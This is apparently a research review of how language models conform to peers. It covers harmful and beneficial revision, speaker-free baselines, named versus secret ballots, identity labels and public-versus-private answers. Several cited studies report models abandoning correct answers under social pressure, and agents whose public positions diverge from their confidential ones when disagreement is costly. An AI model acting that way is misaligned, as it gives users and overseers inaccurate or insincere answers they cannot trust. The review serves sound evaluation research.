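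The backfiring score is harder to interpret. It can detect backfiring only on texts to which the judge gave both labels when alone, because a label the judge never chose can't become rarer. In the second round, the judge always sees its own earlier answer, which disagrees with the peer. If it repeats that answer, it will choose the peer's label less often than it did alone, which counts as backfiring. When Laustsen and colleagues removed the judge's own answer from the prompt, Qwen-72B's backfiring score against Llama-70B shrank from −0.58 to −0.03 and its influence score rose from 0.13 to 0.76. Llama-70B hardly changed in the same test. To separate resistance to a peer from repetition, a tester needs another condition in which the judge sees its own earlier answer and no peer.

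| Score | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | Any change of answer | Whether the change went toward the group |
| Harmful revision | Right alone, wrong afterwards | Moves between wrong answers, and whether the new error was the group's |
| Beneficial revision | Wrong alone, right afterwards | Moves between wrong answers |
| Conformity shift | Change in how often the model gives the group's answer | How much room there was to move |
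| Total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence | Any change in the distribution of answers | The direction of the change |
| Influence and backfiring scores | Gains and losses in the probability of the peer's answer | Whether a loss came from the peer or from the model repeating itself |

### How the response grows with the group

A test with six peers gives one point on a curve. The best-known account of the whole curve is Social Impact Theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latané published in 1981. According to this theory, a group's influence depends on the number of people in it, their strength (such as status or expertise) and their immediacy (how close they are in space, time or social ties). *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion change, writes the effect of number as a power law:

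$$F(N) \propto N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 1$$

Because the exponent $\alpha$ is below 1, each additional person adds less influence than the one before. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four people have twice the influence of one, and sixteen have four times. The review also notes that experiments on social impact have typically used people without strong prior opinions. Their exponents may not apply to a test of whether a model abandons a correct answer that it gives when alone.

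*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) applied the theory to 12 open-weight models that can read images. In one task, a model sees three coloured squares and has to say which of two matches the third. The researchers used only images that the model always judged correctly when alone. They then added up to ten wrong replies from other participants and recorded the probability of a wrong answer for each number of replies. For most models this probability kept rising up to ten replies, but for a few it levelled off at three or four, as it did for Asch's subjects. Replies from scientists or judges had more effect than replies from children, and nearby participants had more effect than distant ones.

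These results agree with the theory that number, strength and immediacy all matter. They don't test the power law, because Bellina and colleagues summarised each curve by the area under it instead of fitting one. The area is convenient for comparing conditions but hides the curve's shape. For example, a model whose error rate jumps from zero to 40% with the first peer and stays there has the same area, up to ten peers, as one whose error rate climbs steadily from zero to 76%.

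*Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (Gu, Cao and Zhu, 2026) estimates the exponent directly. Six small open-weight models read other participants' arguments on debate topics and then supported or opposed the motion. The paper measures influence as a change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of supporting and opposing the motion. Four peers had 1.16 to 1.28 times the total influence of two in the models for which the paper reports this comparison. Doubling the group multiplies influence by $2^{\alpha}$, so the exponent lies between 0.21 and 0.36. No single formula worked for every model. For two of the six, a plain average of the peers' individual effects predicted the results best, which means that adding more peers of the same kind would not increase their total influence.

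Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found an S-shaped curve instead. They kept the group at ten peers and varied the share that disagreed with the model from 0% to 100%. Few answers switched when disagreement was low and nearly all did when it was high, with a steep rise in between. On average, more than 70% of the peers had to disagree before Gemini 1.5 Flash switched in half its runs. For GPT-4o-mini, which they tested on fewer questions, the threshold was 40% to 50%.

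The S-shape and the power law can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. A probability follows from log-odds $z$ through

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Raising $z$ from −4 to −2 increases the probability of switching only from 2% to 12%, but the same increase from −1 to 1 raises it from 27% to 73%. A steady increase in the log-odds therefore produces an S-shaped curve in the share of switched answers, so a flat stretch of the curve near 0% or 100% is weak evidence that extra peers have no effect.

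Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not measure what the model would have answered alone. They assigned it a starting answer by stating in the prompt that it had previously answered "Yes" or "No". This complicates one of their main findings, that the threshold depends on the starting answer. On questions about whether the model values green energy, it took 85% disagreement to move it from "Yes" to "No" but only 63% to move it from "No" to "Yes". They interpret this as a difference in how firmly the model holds values. A simpler possibility is that the model would have said "Yes" on its own, so peers who disagreed with an assigned "No" were moving it back to the answer it would have given anyway.

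### The same answer with nobody behind it

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) measured the speaker-free floor by asserting the same answer with and without a speaker. They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the same 2,500 questions as the study of harmful and beneficial revision.

Because the model's weights are open, the researchers could read the probability of each option directly instead of sampling many runs. They took the most probable option as the model's answer. This removes chance from the comparison, so any change between the first and second readings comes from what happened in between. The model's first answer stayed in the conversation, six lines then asserted an answer, and the model saw the question again. In the main condition, the six lines asserted the wrong option that the model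 had rated most probable.

The speaker-free version introduced the lines only as text that had appeared before the final answer, and each line stated an option, such as "The answer is B". Another version put "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on before the same words. A third used names and a conversational style, as in "I'm fairly sure it's B". The last attributed the answers to a panel of expert professors. Two baselines asserted no answer. One asked the model to double-check, and the other gave it six neutral reminders to review the question.

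| Text before the second answer | Harmful revision, wrong answer asserted | Beneficial revision, correct answer asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check (no answer asserted) | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders (no answer asserted) | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Answer with no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Answer from numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Answer from named people in conversation | 66.8% | 63.4% |
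| Answer from an expert panel | 79.4% | 78.4% |

The speaker-free floor is 66.5%, more than six times the rate for a plain request to double-check. Researchers running a conventional test with the named people would have reported a conformity rate of 66.8% and attributed it to the group, although the text alone had almost the same effect.

The table also shows that the named people misled models about as much as they corrected them. Compared with the request to double-check, they raised harmful revision by 56.5 points and beneficial revision by 55.8. Qu and colleagues found a larger asymmetry. The two studies used some different models and chose the wrong answer differently, but much of the earlier asymmetry probably came from comparing the unanimous groups with a mixed group that favoured the correct answer.

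### Which part of the text matters

Several controls narrow down what causes the floor. In one, the lines asserted an option that did not exist, such as E on a question with options A to D. Harmful revision fell to 15.2%, within the range of the two baselines, so a line that merely looks like an answer isn't enough to produce the effect. In another, each of the six lines was worded differently. The rate was 65.9%, almost the same as with identical lines, so the models were not just copying a repeated string. The rate was still 60.7% when the lines asserted a randomly chosen wrong option instead of the most tempting one.

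For two of the models, Hu and Qu also hid the answer options and had the models reply in their own words. Harmful revision was then 75.4%, higher than in the main test. But a plain request to double-check produced a rate of about 49%, so the asserted answer added 26.5 points, less than half of what it added in the multiple-choice test. Open-ended answers therefore need their own re-ask baseline.

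The number of lines had a surprising effect. On two models and two datasets, Hu and Qu compared one bare line repeated several times with the same number of differently named speakers, each of whom asserted the answer once:

| Who gives the answer | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differently named speakers | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |
| Nobody (the same line repeated) | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |

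These rates of harmful revision can't be compared with those in the main test, but a single bare statement clearly moved the models more than any number of named speakers did. Hu and Qu conclude that repeated text can imitate the pressure of a majority. In their own figures, however, the effect of the bare text shrank as the line was repeated, which suggests that repetition isn't the main cause. The cause seems to be that the prompt asserts an answer at all. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues had found less conformity when one sentence replaced the list of replies, but their sentence still attributed the answer to the other participants. Repetition may therefore matter more for attributed answers than for bare ones.

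The wording around the answer also affected the rate of harmful revision. In a further test on the same two models and datasets, Hu and Qu kept six identical assertions and changed only a short phrase about their source. The rate was 97.0% with no source, 91.5% for "a person", 98.7% for "an expert" and 98.9% for "a retrieved reference". It fell to 52.0% when they labelled the text an unrelated random string. The text apparently had less influence when there was less reason to treat it as evidence, but even supposedly random text still had some effect.

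Laustsen and colleagues found something similar with real explanations. They swapped the label and explanation of two models, so that each saw its own reasoning presented as the peer's and the peer's reasoning presented as its own. Llama-70B's arguments had little influence on GPT-OSS-20B before the swap, with an influence score of 0.11, but the score rose to 0.39 when GPT-OSS-20B saw its own reasoning presented as the peer's. For Llama-70B, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.43. Both models gave more weight to GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, regardless of which model it was attributed to.

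Asking models for their reasons cannot replace these controls. When models made harmful revisions with no speaker in the prompt, 95.0% of the explanations Hu and Qu collected justified the new answer by the content of the question. Another 2.9% cited other people, although the prompt mentioned none.

### Subtracting the floor

To estimate what a named source adds, Hu and Qu subtract the floor from the rate with that source:

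$$\text{increment} = HRR_{\text{source}} - HRR_{\text{no source}}$$

where $HRR$ is the harmful revision rate. For the expert panel this is 79.4 − 66.5 = 12.9 points. The full rate then breaks down as

$$79.4 = 10.3 + 56.2 + 12.9$$

The first term is the rate after a plain request to double-check, the second is what the bare assertion adds, and the third is what the experts add to the assertion. A tester who subtracted only the first term would attribute 69.1 points to the experts instead of 12.9. Most of the 12.9 points came from introducing the speakers as a panel of professors. On questions where the models had been less than 90% sure, the word "Expert" alone added 1.9 points to the floor, and the introduction added another 8.8.

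For the numbered people, the increment is 57.4 − 66.5 = −9.1 points, so the same answer was less persuasive from "Person 1" than from nobody. People still had influence, since their rate is 47.1 points above the rate for the request to double-check. A likely reason for the drop is that a bare statement reads like a fact, or even like an answer key, while an anonymous person's label turns it into an opinion. The label also moves the answer later in the line, but that can't explain the drop, because "Expert 1" moves it just as far and produced a rate 22 points higher.

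The average also hides opposite effects in different models. The label lowered harmful revision in Qwen2.5-7B from 91.8% to 60.9% but raised it in Llama-8B from 68.6% to 77.8%. The increment was negative in four of the six models and positive in the other two. A tester should therefore report the increment for each model and keep negative values, because rounding them up to zero would bias the average upwards. The name "speaker-free floor" is a little misleading, because a speaker can push the rate below it.

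The subtraction is fair only if everything except the source stays the same, including the answer, the number of lines and their place in the prompt. In the experiment with different numbers of lines, the gap between named speakers and bare text was −40.3 points with one line and −12.0 with six. Comparing six named speakers with a single bare line would have given a gap of −28.9. The same design can test actions, for example by showing an agent code with no author's name on it.

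Comparing the two conditions question by question also helps. Suppose that out of 100 correct answers, 50 change under both conditions, 20 change only when named peers give the answer, and 15 change only when the answer appears without a speaker. The increment is 5 points, but the presence of speakers altered the outcome on 35 questions. A small increment can mean that the source hardly matters, or that it causes changes on some questions and prevents them on others.

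The increment also measures something narrower than a group's influence. Under informational influence, an agent treats what others say as evidence, but a model may treat a bare statement as evidence too. Subtracting the floor removes the effect that the two share. If a teammate's message leads an agent to abandon a correct answer, the teammate has caused the error even if an unsigned note would have done the same. The difference from the re-ask baseline is therefore the better estimate of how much harm such messages do, while the increment shows whether it matters that somebody appears to have sent them.

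The speaker-free condition may still imply a speaker, because a prompt always comes from someone and a model could take an unexplained "The answer is B" as a hint from the user. To test for this, Hu and Qu placed the answer in a retrieved reference, an unknown webpage or a corrupted log, and harmful revision ranged from 67.7% to 80.4%. The model is less likely to read these versions as a hint from the user, but all still present the answer as something that might be true.

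We can't assume that the floor is the same size in other models. It varied from 42.0% in Gemma-2-9B to 91.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, and all six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The small models gave up most of their correct answers for a randomly chosen wrong one, while the stronger commercial models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested hardly ever adopted a word with a very different meaning, even when ten participants had chosen it. The floor may therefore be much lower in stronger models for implausible answers, but it could still be large for plausible ones. We can't tell from the 49-point shift toward another preferred word, because that experiment had no condition in which the word appeared without participants.

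## Telling use of information from fitting in

Suppose an agent prefers one of two database tools, hears that four teammates prefer the other, and votes with them. The vote alone doesn't show whether the influence was informational or normative. Subtracting the effect of the same statement without a speaker doesn't separate the two either, because attributing the statement to a named teammate can add both evidence and social pressure.

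A tester can separate use of information from fitting in by changing what the peers know and who will see the vote, one at a time. The first change measures use of information, and the second measures fitting in. Suppose the agent follows uninformed peers in 20% of secret votes. If this rises to 50% when the peers have tried both tools and the votes are still secret, the peers' knowledge accounts for 30 percentage points. If it rises to 35% when the peers are uninformed but will see the vote, the audience accounts for 15. Neither change explains the original 20%, which could come from chance, from the text itself or from the little evidence that even an uninformed opinion provides.

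### Changing the audience in 1955

Deutsch and Gerard's partition experiment is the model for changing the audience. In the face-to-face version, each student sat with three confederates. In the anonymous version, four real students sat behind partitions, each with a panel of lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. The experimenters told each of them that they were Subject No. 3 and controlled the lights, so every student saw the same pattern of wrong answers that the confederates gave aloud. The drop in errors behind the partitions therefore estimates the effect of facing the group. The estimate is imperfect because a confederate's voice and expression can also convey how sure he is.

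Students behind the partitions still made far more errors than Asch's control subjects, who judged alone and averaged less than one error each. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the remaining errors to informational influence, which they compared to changing one's mind because a trusted measuring instrument gives a different reading. But they never varied what the other students knew. They did have students judge some of the lines from memory, which raised average errors from 2.20 to 2.60. They expected uncertainty to strengthen both influences, though, so making the questions harder doesn't separate the two and is a poor substitute for varying what the peers know.

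The theatre tickets raise a similar difficulty, because rewarding the group for accuracy creates an obligation to the group but could also persuade a student that the others are trying harder and so are more likely to be right. Deutsch and Gerard answered that students in both versions had equal reason to think the others were motivated and able to judge correctly.

In another part of the experiment, some students wrote down their own answers before seeing the others'. Behind the partitions, students averaged 5.92 errors without writing an answer first, 3.90 when they wrote on a pad and then wiped it clean, and 1.38 when they wrote on signed sheets that the experimenter would collect. A model that answers alone and is then shown its peers' answers in the same conversation has also put its first answer in writing. A tester comparing visible with secret votes therefore has to treat that first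 answer the same way in both conditions.

### A vote with no correct answer

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, varied both the audience and the peers' knowledge in a vote on whether to display bananas or apples in a room. The prompt places the model in a meeting with 19 other people, where the decision is by majority. It gives the model a name, agent_00, and a "current private preference", such as apples. According to the prompt, the model has informally asked some of the others (four in the main comparison), and everyone it asked wants bananas. The model then replies with only its vote.

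Each manipulation is a pair of alternative sentences:

- **Audience:** the ballot is named, so everyone in the group can see the model's vote, or it is secret.
- **Performance review:** the vote will, or will not, count in the model's performance review.
- **Continuing relationship:** the peers are regular teammates with whom the model has worked and will work again, or strangers it will not work with after the meeting.
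- **Informed peers:** the peers have seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting, or they have not.

The ballot is named in the review and relationship conditions. The researchers ran each condition 120 times and also swapped the fruits, averaging the two directions so that a general liking for one fruit could not pass for conformity. The conformity rate $r$ is the share of votes for the peers' fruit, which gives two estimates:

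$$\text{normative effect} = r_{\text{named}} - r_{\text{secret}} \qquad \text{informational effect} = r_{\text{informed}} - r_{\text{uninformed}}$$

| Model | Named ballot | Performance review | Continuing relationship | Informed peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | rise | rise | rise | rise |
| GPT-4o mini | rise | rise | rise | rise |
| Gemini 2.5 | rise | rise | rise | rise |
| GPT-5.1 | almost no response | large rise | rise | rise |
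| Llama 3.1 70B | rise, to 100% | rise | no room to rise | rise |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no response | no response | no response | no response |

Five of the six models therefore conformed more in response to at least one social change that gave no information about the peers' knowledge of the room. One of them, GPT-5.1, would have appeared free of normative conformity in a test that varied only the ballot, but it reacted strongly once the vote counted in a review.

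Some of the comparisons are harder to interpret than the one between named and secret ballots. Llama 3.1 70B already followed its peers in every run with a named ballot and no mention of a review, so announcing a review could not have raised its conformity. The sentence ruling out a review must have lowered it instead, perhaps because the model took the sentence as permission to vote independently. A third version with no sentence about reviews would show how much of the effect in the other models came from being told there would be no review. The relationship condition mixes a shared future, which gives a reason to fit in, with a shared past, which gives a reason to trust the teammates' judgement.

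The 120 runs also provide less evidence than 120 independent trials would. Bito and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 or 0.1 for every model except GPT-5.1, where they couldn't change it. At those settings, repeated runs of one prompt are nearly identical. A conformity rate of 50% could mean that a model always switched from apples to bananas and never from bananas to apples. A tester would learn more from ten differently worded votes on different subjects than from another hundred runs of this one.

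Bito and colleagues also tried to make models conform to particular speakers. They added a record of past meetings in which agent_57 spoke first, others agreed and the group adopted the proposal. Four of the six models then followed agent_57 more often than a speaker who didn't appear in the record. The record could have made agent_57 seem either popular or a good judge, so this test doesn't separate fitting in from use of information. In another test, a new speaker wore the same colour of shirt as agent_57. Three models followed this speaker more than one in a different colour, one did the reverse, and two never conformed to either. Shirt colour has no bearing on fruit, but these mixed results are only weak evidence of either influence.

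### Comparing the two influences inside a model

If named ballots and informed peers both make a model switch, they might do so through the same internal process. Bito and colleagues looked for a difference in Llama 3.1 70B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes on a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at every layer $l$ just before the model began its reply, and subtracted those from the version without the manipulation:

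$$\Delta h_l = h_l^{\text{with}} - h_l^{\text{without}}$$

They did this once for the named and secret ballots and once for the informed and uninformed peers. They compared the two difference vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity was negative up to about layer 25. After layer 30, each vector's direction stayed fairly steady from layer to layer, and over the last five layers the two vectors rapidly became more alike. Bito and colleagues suggest that the early layers represent the two kinds of conformity differently, and that the vectors converge late because both kinds involve producing an answer.

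The early difference could simply reflect the topics of the prompts. One pair of sentences is about ballots and the other is about wall colour and lighting, so the vectors would probably differ even in a model that never conformed. The subtraction compares two prompts, rather than runs in which the model conformed with runs in which it did not. A better test would use several wordings of each manipulation and add an irrelevant pair of sentences, such as one about paper ballots and one about electronic ballots. If the vectors for named ballots and performance reviews resembled each other more than either resembled the vector for informed peers, the case for a separate normative process would be much stronger. Adding the named-ballot vector to the activations during a secret vote would then show whether it raises conformity or merely accompanies the sentence about named ballots.

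### Advice with a known value

The fruit vote shows whether informed peers have more influence, but not how much influence their information should have. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with an information cascade, a design from behavioural economics in which people combine a private clue with the visible decisions of others. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, chose between two equally likely options. Each model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, whom the prompt described as human or AI. The clue and each adviser had the same stated accuracy, $q$. Each model did three 52-trial tasks, three times each.

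In the medical task, for example, $q$ is two thirds. A patient is vomiting, which points to appendicitis, but two clinicians diagnose diverticulitis. According to Bayes' rule, the log-odds in favour of an option are

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (n_{\text{for}} - n_{\text{against}})\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $n_{\text{for}}$ and $n_{\text{against}}$ count the pieces of evidence on each side. Two clinicians against one symptom leave a net one in favour of diverticulitis, so its probability is two thirds. A model that abandons its own clue here is reasoning correctly, although a standard conformity test would count the switch against it.

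The models nearly always chose the more likely option, and did so more often as the evidence grew. In the medical task, they chose it 93.9% of the time when its probability was 0.67 and 100% of the time when it was 0.89. Zhong and colleagues conclude that informational influence is the main driver. However, because every clue and adviser had the same accuracy, the more likely option was always the one that more of them supported. A model that only counted them would have made the same choices. Giving the advisers different accuracies, so that one good adviser sometimes outweighs two poor ones, would test whether models consider accuracy or only count.

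To estimate the weight of each source, the researchers fitted

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_P I_P + \beta_H I_H + \beta_A I_A + b_k + \varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the first option, and $I_P$, $I_H$ and $I_A$ are the private, human and AI information. The term $b_k$ allows for a constant bias in model $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. They fitted all three tasks together and let the weights differ between them. A weight of 1 means that the model uses a source exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

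| Task | Accuracy $q$ | Weight of private clue | Weight of human advice | Weight of AI advice | Sided with private clue when evidence was tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 40% |
| Medical | 0.667 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 61% |

In the medical and investment tasks, the models gave every source too little weight. In the legal task, where the information was barely better than chance, they gave the advisers too much weight and leaned toward them in ties. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a shift to "normative-like" conformity under high uncertainty. Deutsch and Gerard's theory offers some support for this interpretation. They argued that when a question is hard for everybody, people have no special reason to trust the others' judgement, but their own loss of confidence makes them more open to normative influence.

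The effect is modest, though. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule only if each piece of information enters the equation as its log-odds, which is 0.20 at $q = 0.55$. One adviser should then move a model from 50% to 55%, while a weight of 1.55 moves it to 57.7%. In the medical task, the "conservative" weight of 0.66 moves a model to 61% instead of 67%, which is a larger error. When information is as weak as $q = 0.55$, small quirks in how models report confidence can produce large weights. For instance, rounding 55% up to 60% would double the weight.

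Rounding wouldn't explain why the models favoured the advisers over the private clue, but they may have had an informational reason for that too. A model could reasonably doubt the prompt's claim that experienced lawyers are right only 55% of the time. The tasks also differed in subject as well as uncertainty, so the legal setting may have mattered more than the accuracy. Testing each accuracy in each setting would separate the two, and using invented clues with no real-world associations would remove the influence of outside knowledge.

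Even then, a weight above 1 would show only that a model relies on advice more than it should. The study never changed who would see the answer, and Zhong and colleagues themselves leave open whether the pattern is a by-product of training text or a learned habit of agreeing. The obvious next step is to combine this design with the named ballot:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_P I_P + (\beta_S + \gamma V)\,I_S$$

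Here $I_S$ is the advisers' information, $\beta_S$ is its weight when the answer is secret, and $V$ is 1 if the advisers will see the answer and 0 if they won't. The advice is equally good in both cases, so a positive $\gamma$ would mean that the advice has more influence when the advisers will see the answer.

### Shared identity and allies

A tester can also keep the peers' answers the same and change who the peers are. Soffer and colleagues did this with their 12 open-weight models and seven scripted peers. They scored only questions that the model had answered correctly in a separate conversation, and each peer gave a single letter with no reasons. One added sentence placed the model in a group, and a label beside each peer's answer showed whether that peer belonged to it. The pairs of groups were AI systems and humans, the model's own family and GPT models, or simply Group Blue and Group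 Green.

Averaged over the three kinds of group, models conformed to a unanimous wrong majority 13.3% of the time with no labels, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's group and 7.6% when they belonged to the other group. The colour labels were the least informative but had the largest effect. Models conformed to peers from the other colour group only 4.2% of the time, compared with 6.9% for peers from another model family and 11.8% for humans. Swapping blue and green changed the rates by less than one percentage point, so the colours themselves didn't matter.

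The researchers then replaced one of the seven wrong peers with an ally who gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiment a partner like this removed most of the conformity. Without group labels, the models' average hardly moved, from 13.3% to 14.1%. With labels, the result depended on which group the ally came from:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
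|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When a peer from the other group answered correctly, the models were more likely to give their own group's wrong answer. This is hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence, because replacing a wrong peer with a right one weakens the case for the wrong answer. Including a peer from the other group may have made the labels more noticeable, since the models could then compare two groups instead of seeing seven identical labels.

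With unlabelled peers, the smaller models behaved more as if they were counting answers. In models of up to four billion parameters, conformity was 27.8% with no allies, 29.2% with one, 25.2% with two, 15.2% with three and 3.5% with four, the point at which the correct peers outnumbered the wrong ones. A rule of copying the most common answer would explain much of this without any pressure to belong.

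Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the identity effects. Conformity was then 6.7% without labels, 8.1% when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from the other group. On average, neither labelled rate differed significantly from the unlabelled one. When the majority came from the other group, an ally from the model's own group still lowered conformity from 5.6% to 3.9%.

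Shared identity might give a model a reason to fit in or a reason to trust the others, and the design holds neither constant.

### Rival explanations and their controls

A model may treat a sentence about a named ballot as an instruction. Prompts seldom mention irrelevant details, so the model could take the sentence as a cue to act out a familiar story in which people give in when others are watching. The best reply is that social text alone doesn't have this effect. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) found that ten models' public and confidential positions differed about 3% of the time at baseline. This rate rose to roughly 40% when the background story gave the agent something to lose by disagreeing, but stayed near the baseline when the story strengthened the agent's own role. In *Phantom Consensus* by Sheshanarayana, Pal and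 colleagues (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash made the right decision in 77.6% of cases alone and 75.2% after neutral comments from others, but only 61.2% after comments that hinted at what the group wanted.

This shows that the content of the social text matters, but a model acting out a story would respond to content too. One precaution is to disguise the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes a design in which half the prompts name the famous experiment and half present the same task as routine. Some versions also replace Asch's lines with invented symbols. A more decisive control would separate the audience from the peers who give their opinions. Suppose the model prefers apples and four people tell it that they want bananas, but only the other fifteen, who want apples, will see its vote. A model that behaves as if approval mattered should vote for apples more often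 than it would in a secret ballot. One that takes "named ballot" as a cue to follow the listed opinions should still switch to bananas. The secret version must also state what the fifteen want, so that both versions give the model the same information.

Disclosing names can also change more than the audience, since agents can use them to tell whose answer is whose. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), agents voted on one another's answers to hard science questions. Disclosing identities raised the share of GPT-5's votes that went to its own answer from 81.0% to 88.4%, and the group chose GPT-5's answer in 40.9% of tasks instead of 29.8%. Visibility in a real vote therefore needn't increase conformity.

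The prompt assigns the model its preference for apples, so a vote for bananas doesn't show that the model gave up a preference of its own. The model has ignored one line of the prompt in favour of several others. This objection only partly applies to Bito and colleagues' comparison, because the assigned preference is the same in the named and secret versions and can't explain the difference between them. The difference may still not hold for preferences that a model already has. To find out, a tester could ask each model many times, alone, to choose between pairs of harmless options, keep the pairs on which it has a steady favourite, and run the named and secret votes on those. Running the assigned version on the same pairs would show how much the assignment matters.

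A test can miss differences when a model conforms almost always or almost never. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed in 100% of votes, so its result can't show whether continuing relationships increase conformity. If GPT-5.1's rate was close to zero in both versions, its lack of response to the named ballot is also weak evidence of indifference. Using fewer peers, or peers who disagree among themselves, would bring a model's rate below 100%, while using more peers might raise a rate that is near zero. With open-weight models, the tester can also compare the probabilities of the votes, as Hu and Qu did for multiple-choice answers, to detect changes too small to show up in 120 votes.

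Shared identity may signal reliability, as Deutsch and Gerard noted of human groups, whose members often have more experience of one another's judgement. The colour groups are a partial reply, since "Group Blue" gives no reason to expect better answers. Soffer and colleagues went further by replacing the colours with safety credentials, such as having passed a safety audit, and separately varying what they told the model about itself:

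| What the model learns about itself | Wrong majority has the credential | Wrong majority lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The middle row shows that a credential matters even when the model shares no stated identity with the peers, which looks like trust in a source. Within each column the peers' credential is fixed, so the differences come from what the model is told about itself. Self-doubt can't explain all of these differences, because it should make a model without the credential follow any majority more readily, yet such a model followed the credentialed majority slightly less than a model with the credential did. Shared identity therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of the peers' reliability. But most of that gap comes from the alignment wording. Models called "unaligned"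 followed aligned peers 14.9% of the time, compared with 23.0% for models called "safety-aligned", while the labels "unaudited" and "audited" gave nearly equal rates of 22.9% and 24.1%. A model told that it is unaligned may be acting the way it expects an unaligned model to act.

A cleaner control would tell the model that every peer has the same track record, for example 70% of earlier answers correct, and then vary the peers' group colour and the visibility of the model's answer independently. If the model's own group has more influence even when the answer is private, the model probably treats the label as a sign of reliability or follows it out of habit. If this extra influence appears or grows only when the group will see the answer, reliability can't explain the change. The model is then behaving as if its group's approval mattered, although it has nothing to lose in the experiment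 except whatever its training taught it to treat as at stake.

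## Comparing what agents say in public and in private

Comparing named and secret ballots across many separate runs shows how an audience changes votes, but each run produces only one vote. To tell whether an agent that votes with the group has accepted the group's answer, a tester needs a public and a private answer from the same agent at the same point in the discussion.

The full procedure has four steps. The tester asks for the agent's answer before it has read anything from the group. The agent then takes its turns in the discussion. After each turn, the tester asks for a private answer and keeps it out of the discussion so that no other agent can react to it. At the end, the tester removes the group's messages and asks again. If $r$ is the share of answers that match the group's, the useful comparisons are

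$$\text{audience effect} = r_{\text{public}} - r_{\text{private}}$$

$$\text{private change} = r_{\text{private}} - r_{\text{before}} \qquad \text{remaining change} = r_{\text{gone}} - r_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose agents give the group's answer 5% of the time before the discussion, 45% in public, 30% in private during the discussion, and 12% after the group's messages are removed. Of the 40-point rise in public, the audience accounts for 15 points and private change for 25. Seven of those 25 points remain after the messages are removed.

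A private answer can also change without moving toward the group. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) asked agents for their opinions before and after a debate in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*. Some of the later opinions matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything in the debate. The tester therefore has to record which answer the agent gave, as well as whether the answer changed.

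### What makes an answer private

A tester can get a private answer by using a separate context, which is a new call to the model that includes the question but nothing from the group. This answer is a good baseline because the group can't have influenced it, but for the same reason it can't show whether the agent has accepted what the group said. To test acceptance, the tester has to include the discussion in the private call, which makes the call equivalent to Kelman's second questionnaire. The tester then has to assume that the agent gives its own answer instead of summarising what it has just read.

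Another way to compare the two is to give each agent a hidden channel, where it writes private text that the others never see. *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents privately assess the climate of opinion, their risk of isolation and their willingness to speak. A coordinator then chooses who speaks. The private text helps determine what happens in public, so it isn't an independent check on the public statements.

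*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hidden channel with a separate call. In the main task, five agents on a hiring panel choose between two candidates. The shared briefing favours the weaker one, and the agents can discover this only by pooling their private notes. With the hidden channel, each agent wrote a private and a public recommendation in the same reply. With the separate call, the agent saw the same discussion and gave only its private recommendation. The same round often looked like hidden disagreement with the first method, because the private answer tended to stay with the agent's earlier view, but like acceptance with the second, because the private answer had moved to the majority.

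Mansuri and colleagues prefer the separate call because a model tends to keep its private answer consistent with a public answer it has already given. But this tendency would make the private answers in the single reply match the majority more often, and they matched it less often. A likelier explanation is that the discussion prompt reminded agents of their previous recommendation, while the separate call in the hiring task didn't. Such reminders can have a large effect. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), hiding an agent's earlier answer raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers from 8% to 89%.

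A tester can also promise secrecy, as Bito and colleagues did with one sentence in their fruit vote. The promise has an effect only if the model treats it as a reason to answer differently. It could also create a difference between the public and private answers by itself, because asking what an agent really thinks implies that its public answer was something else.

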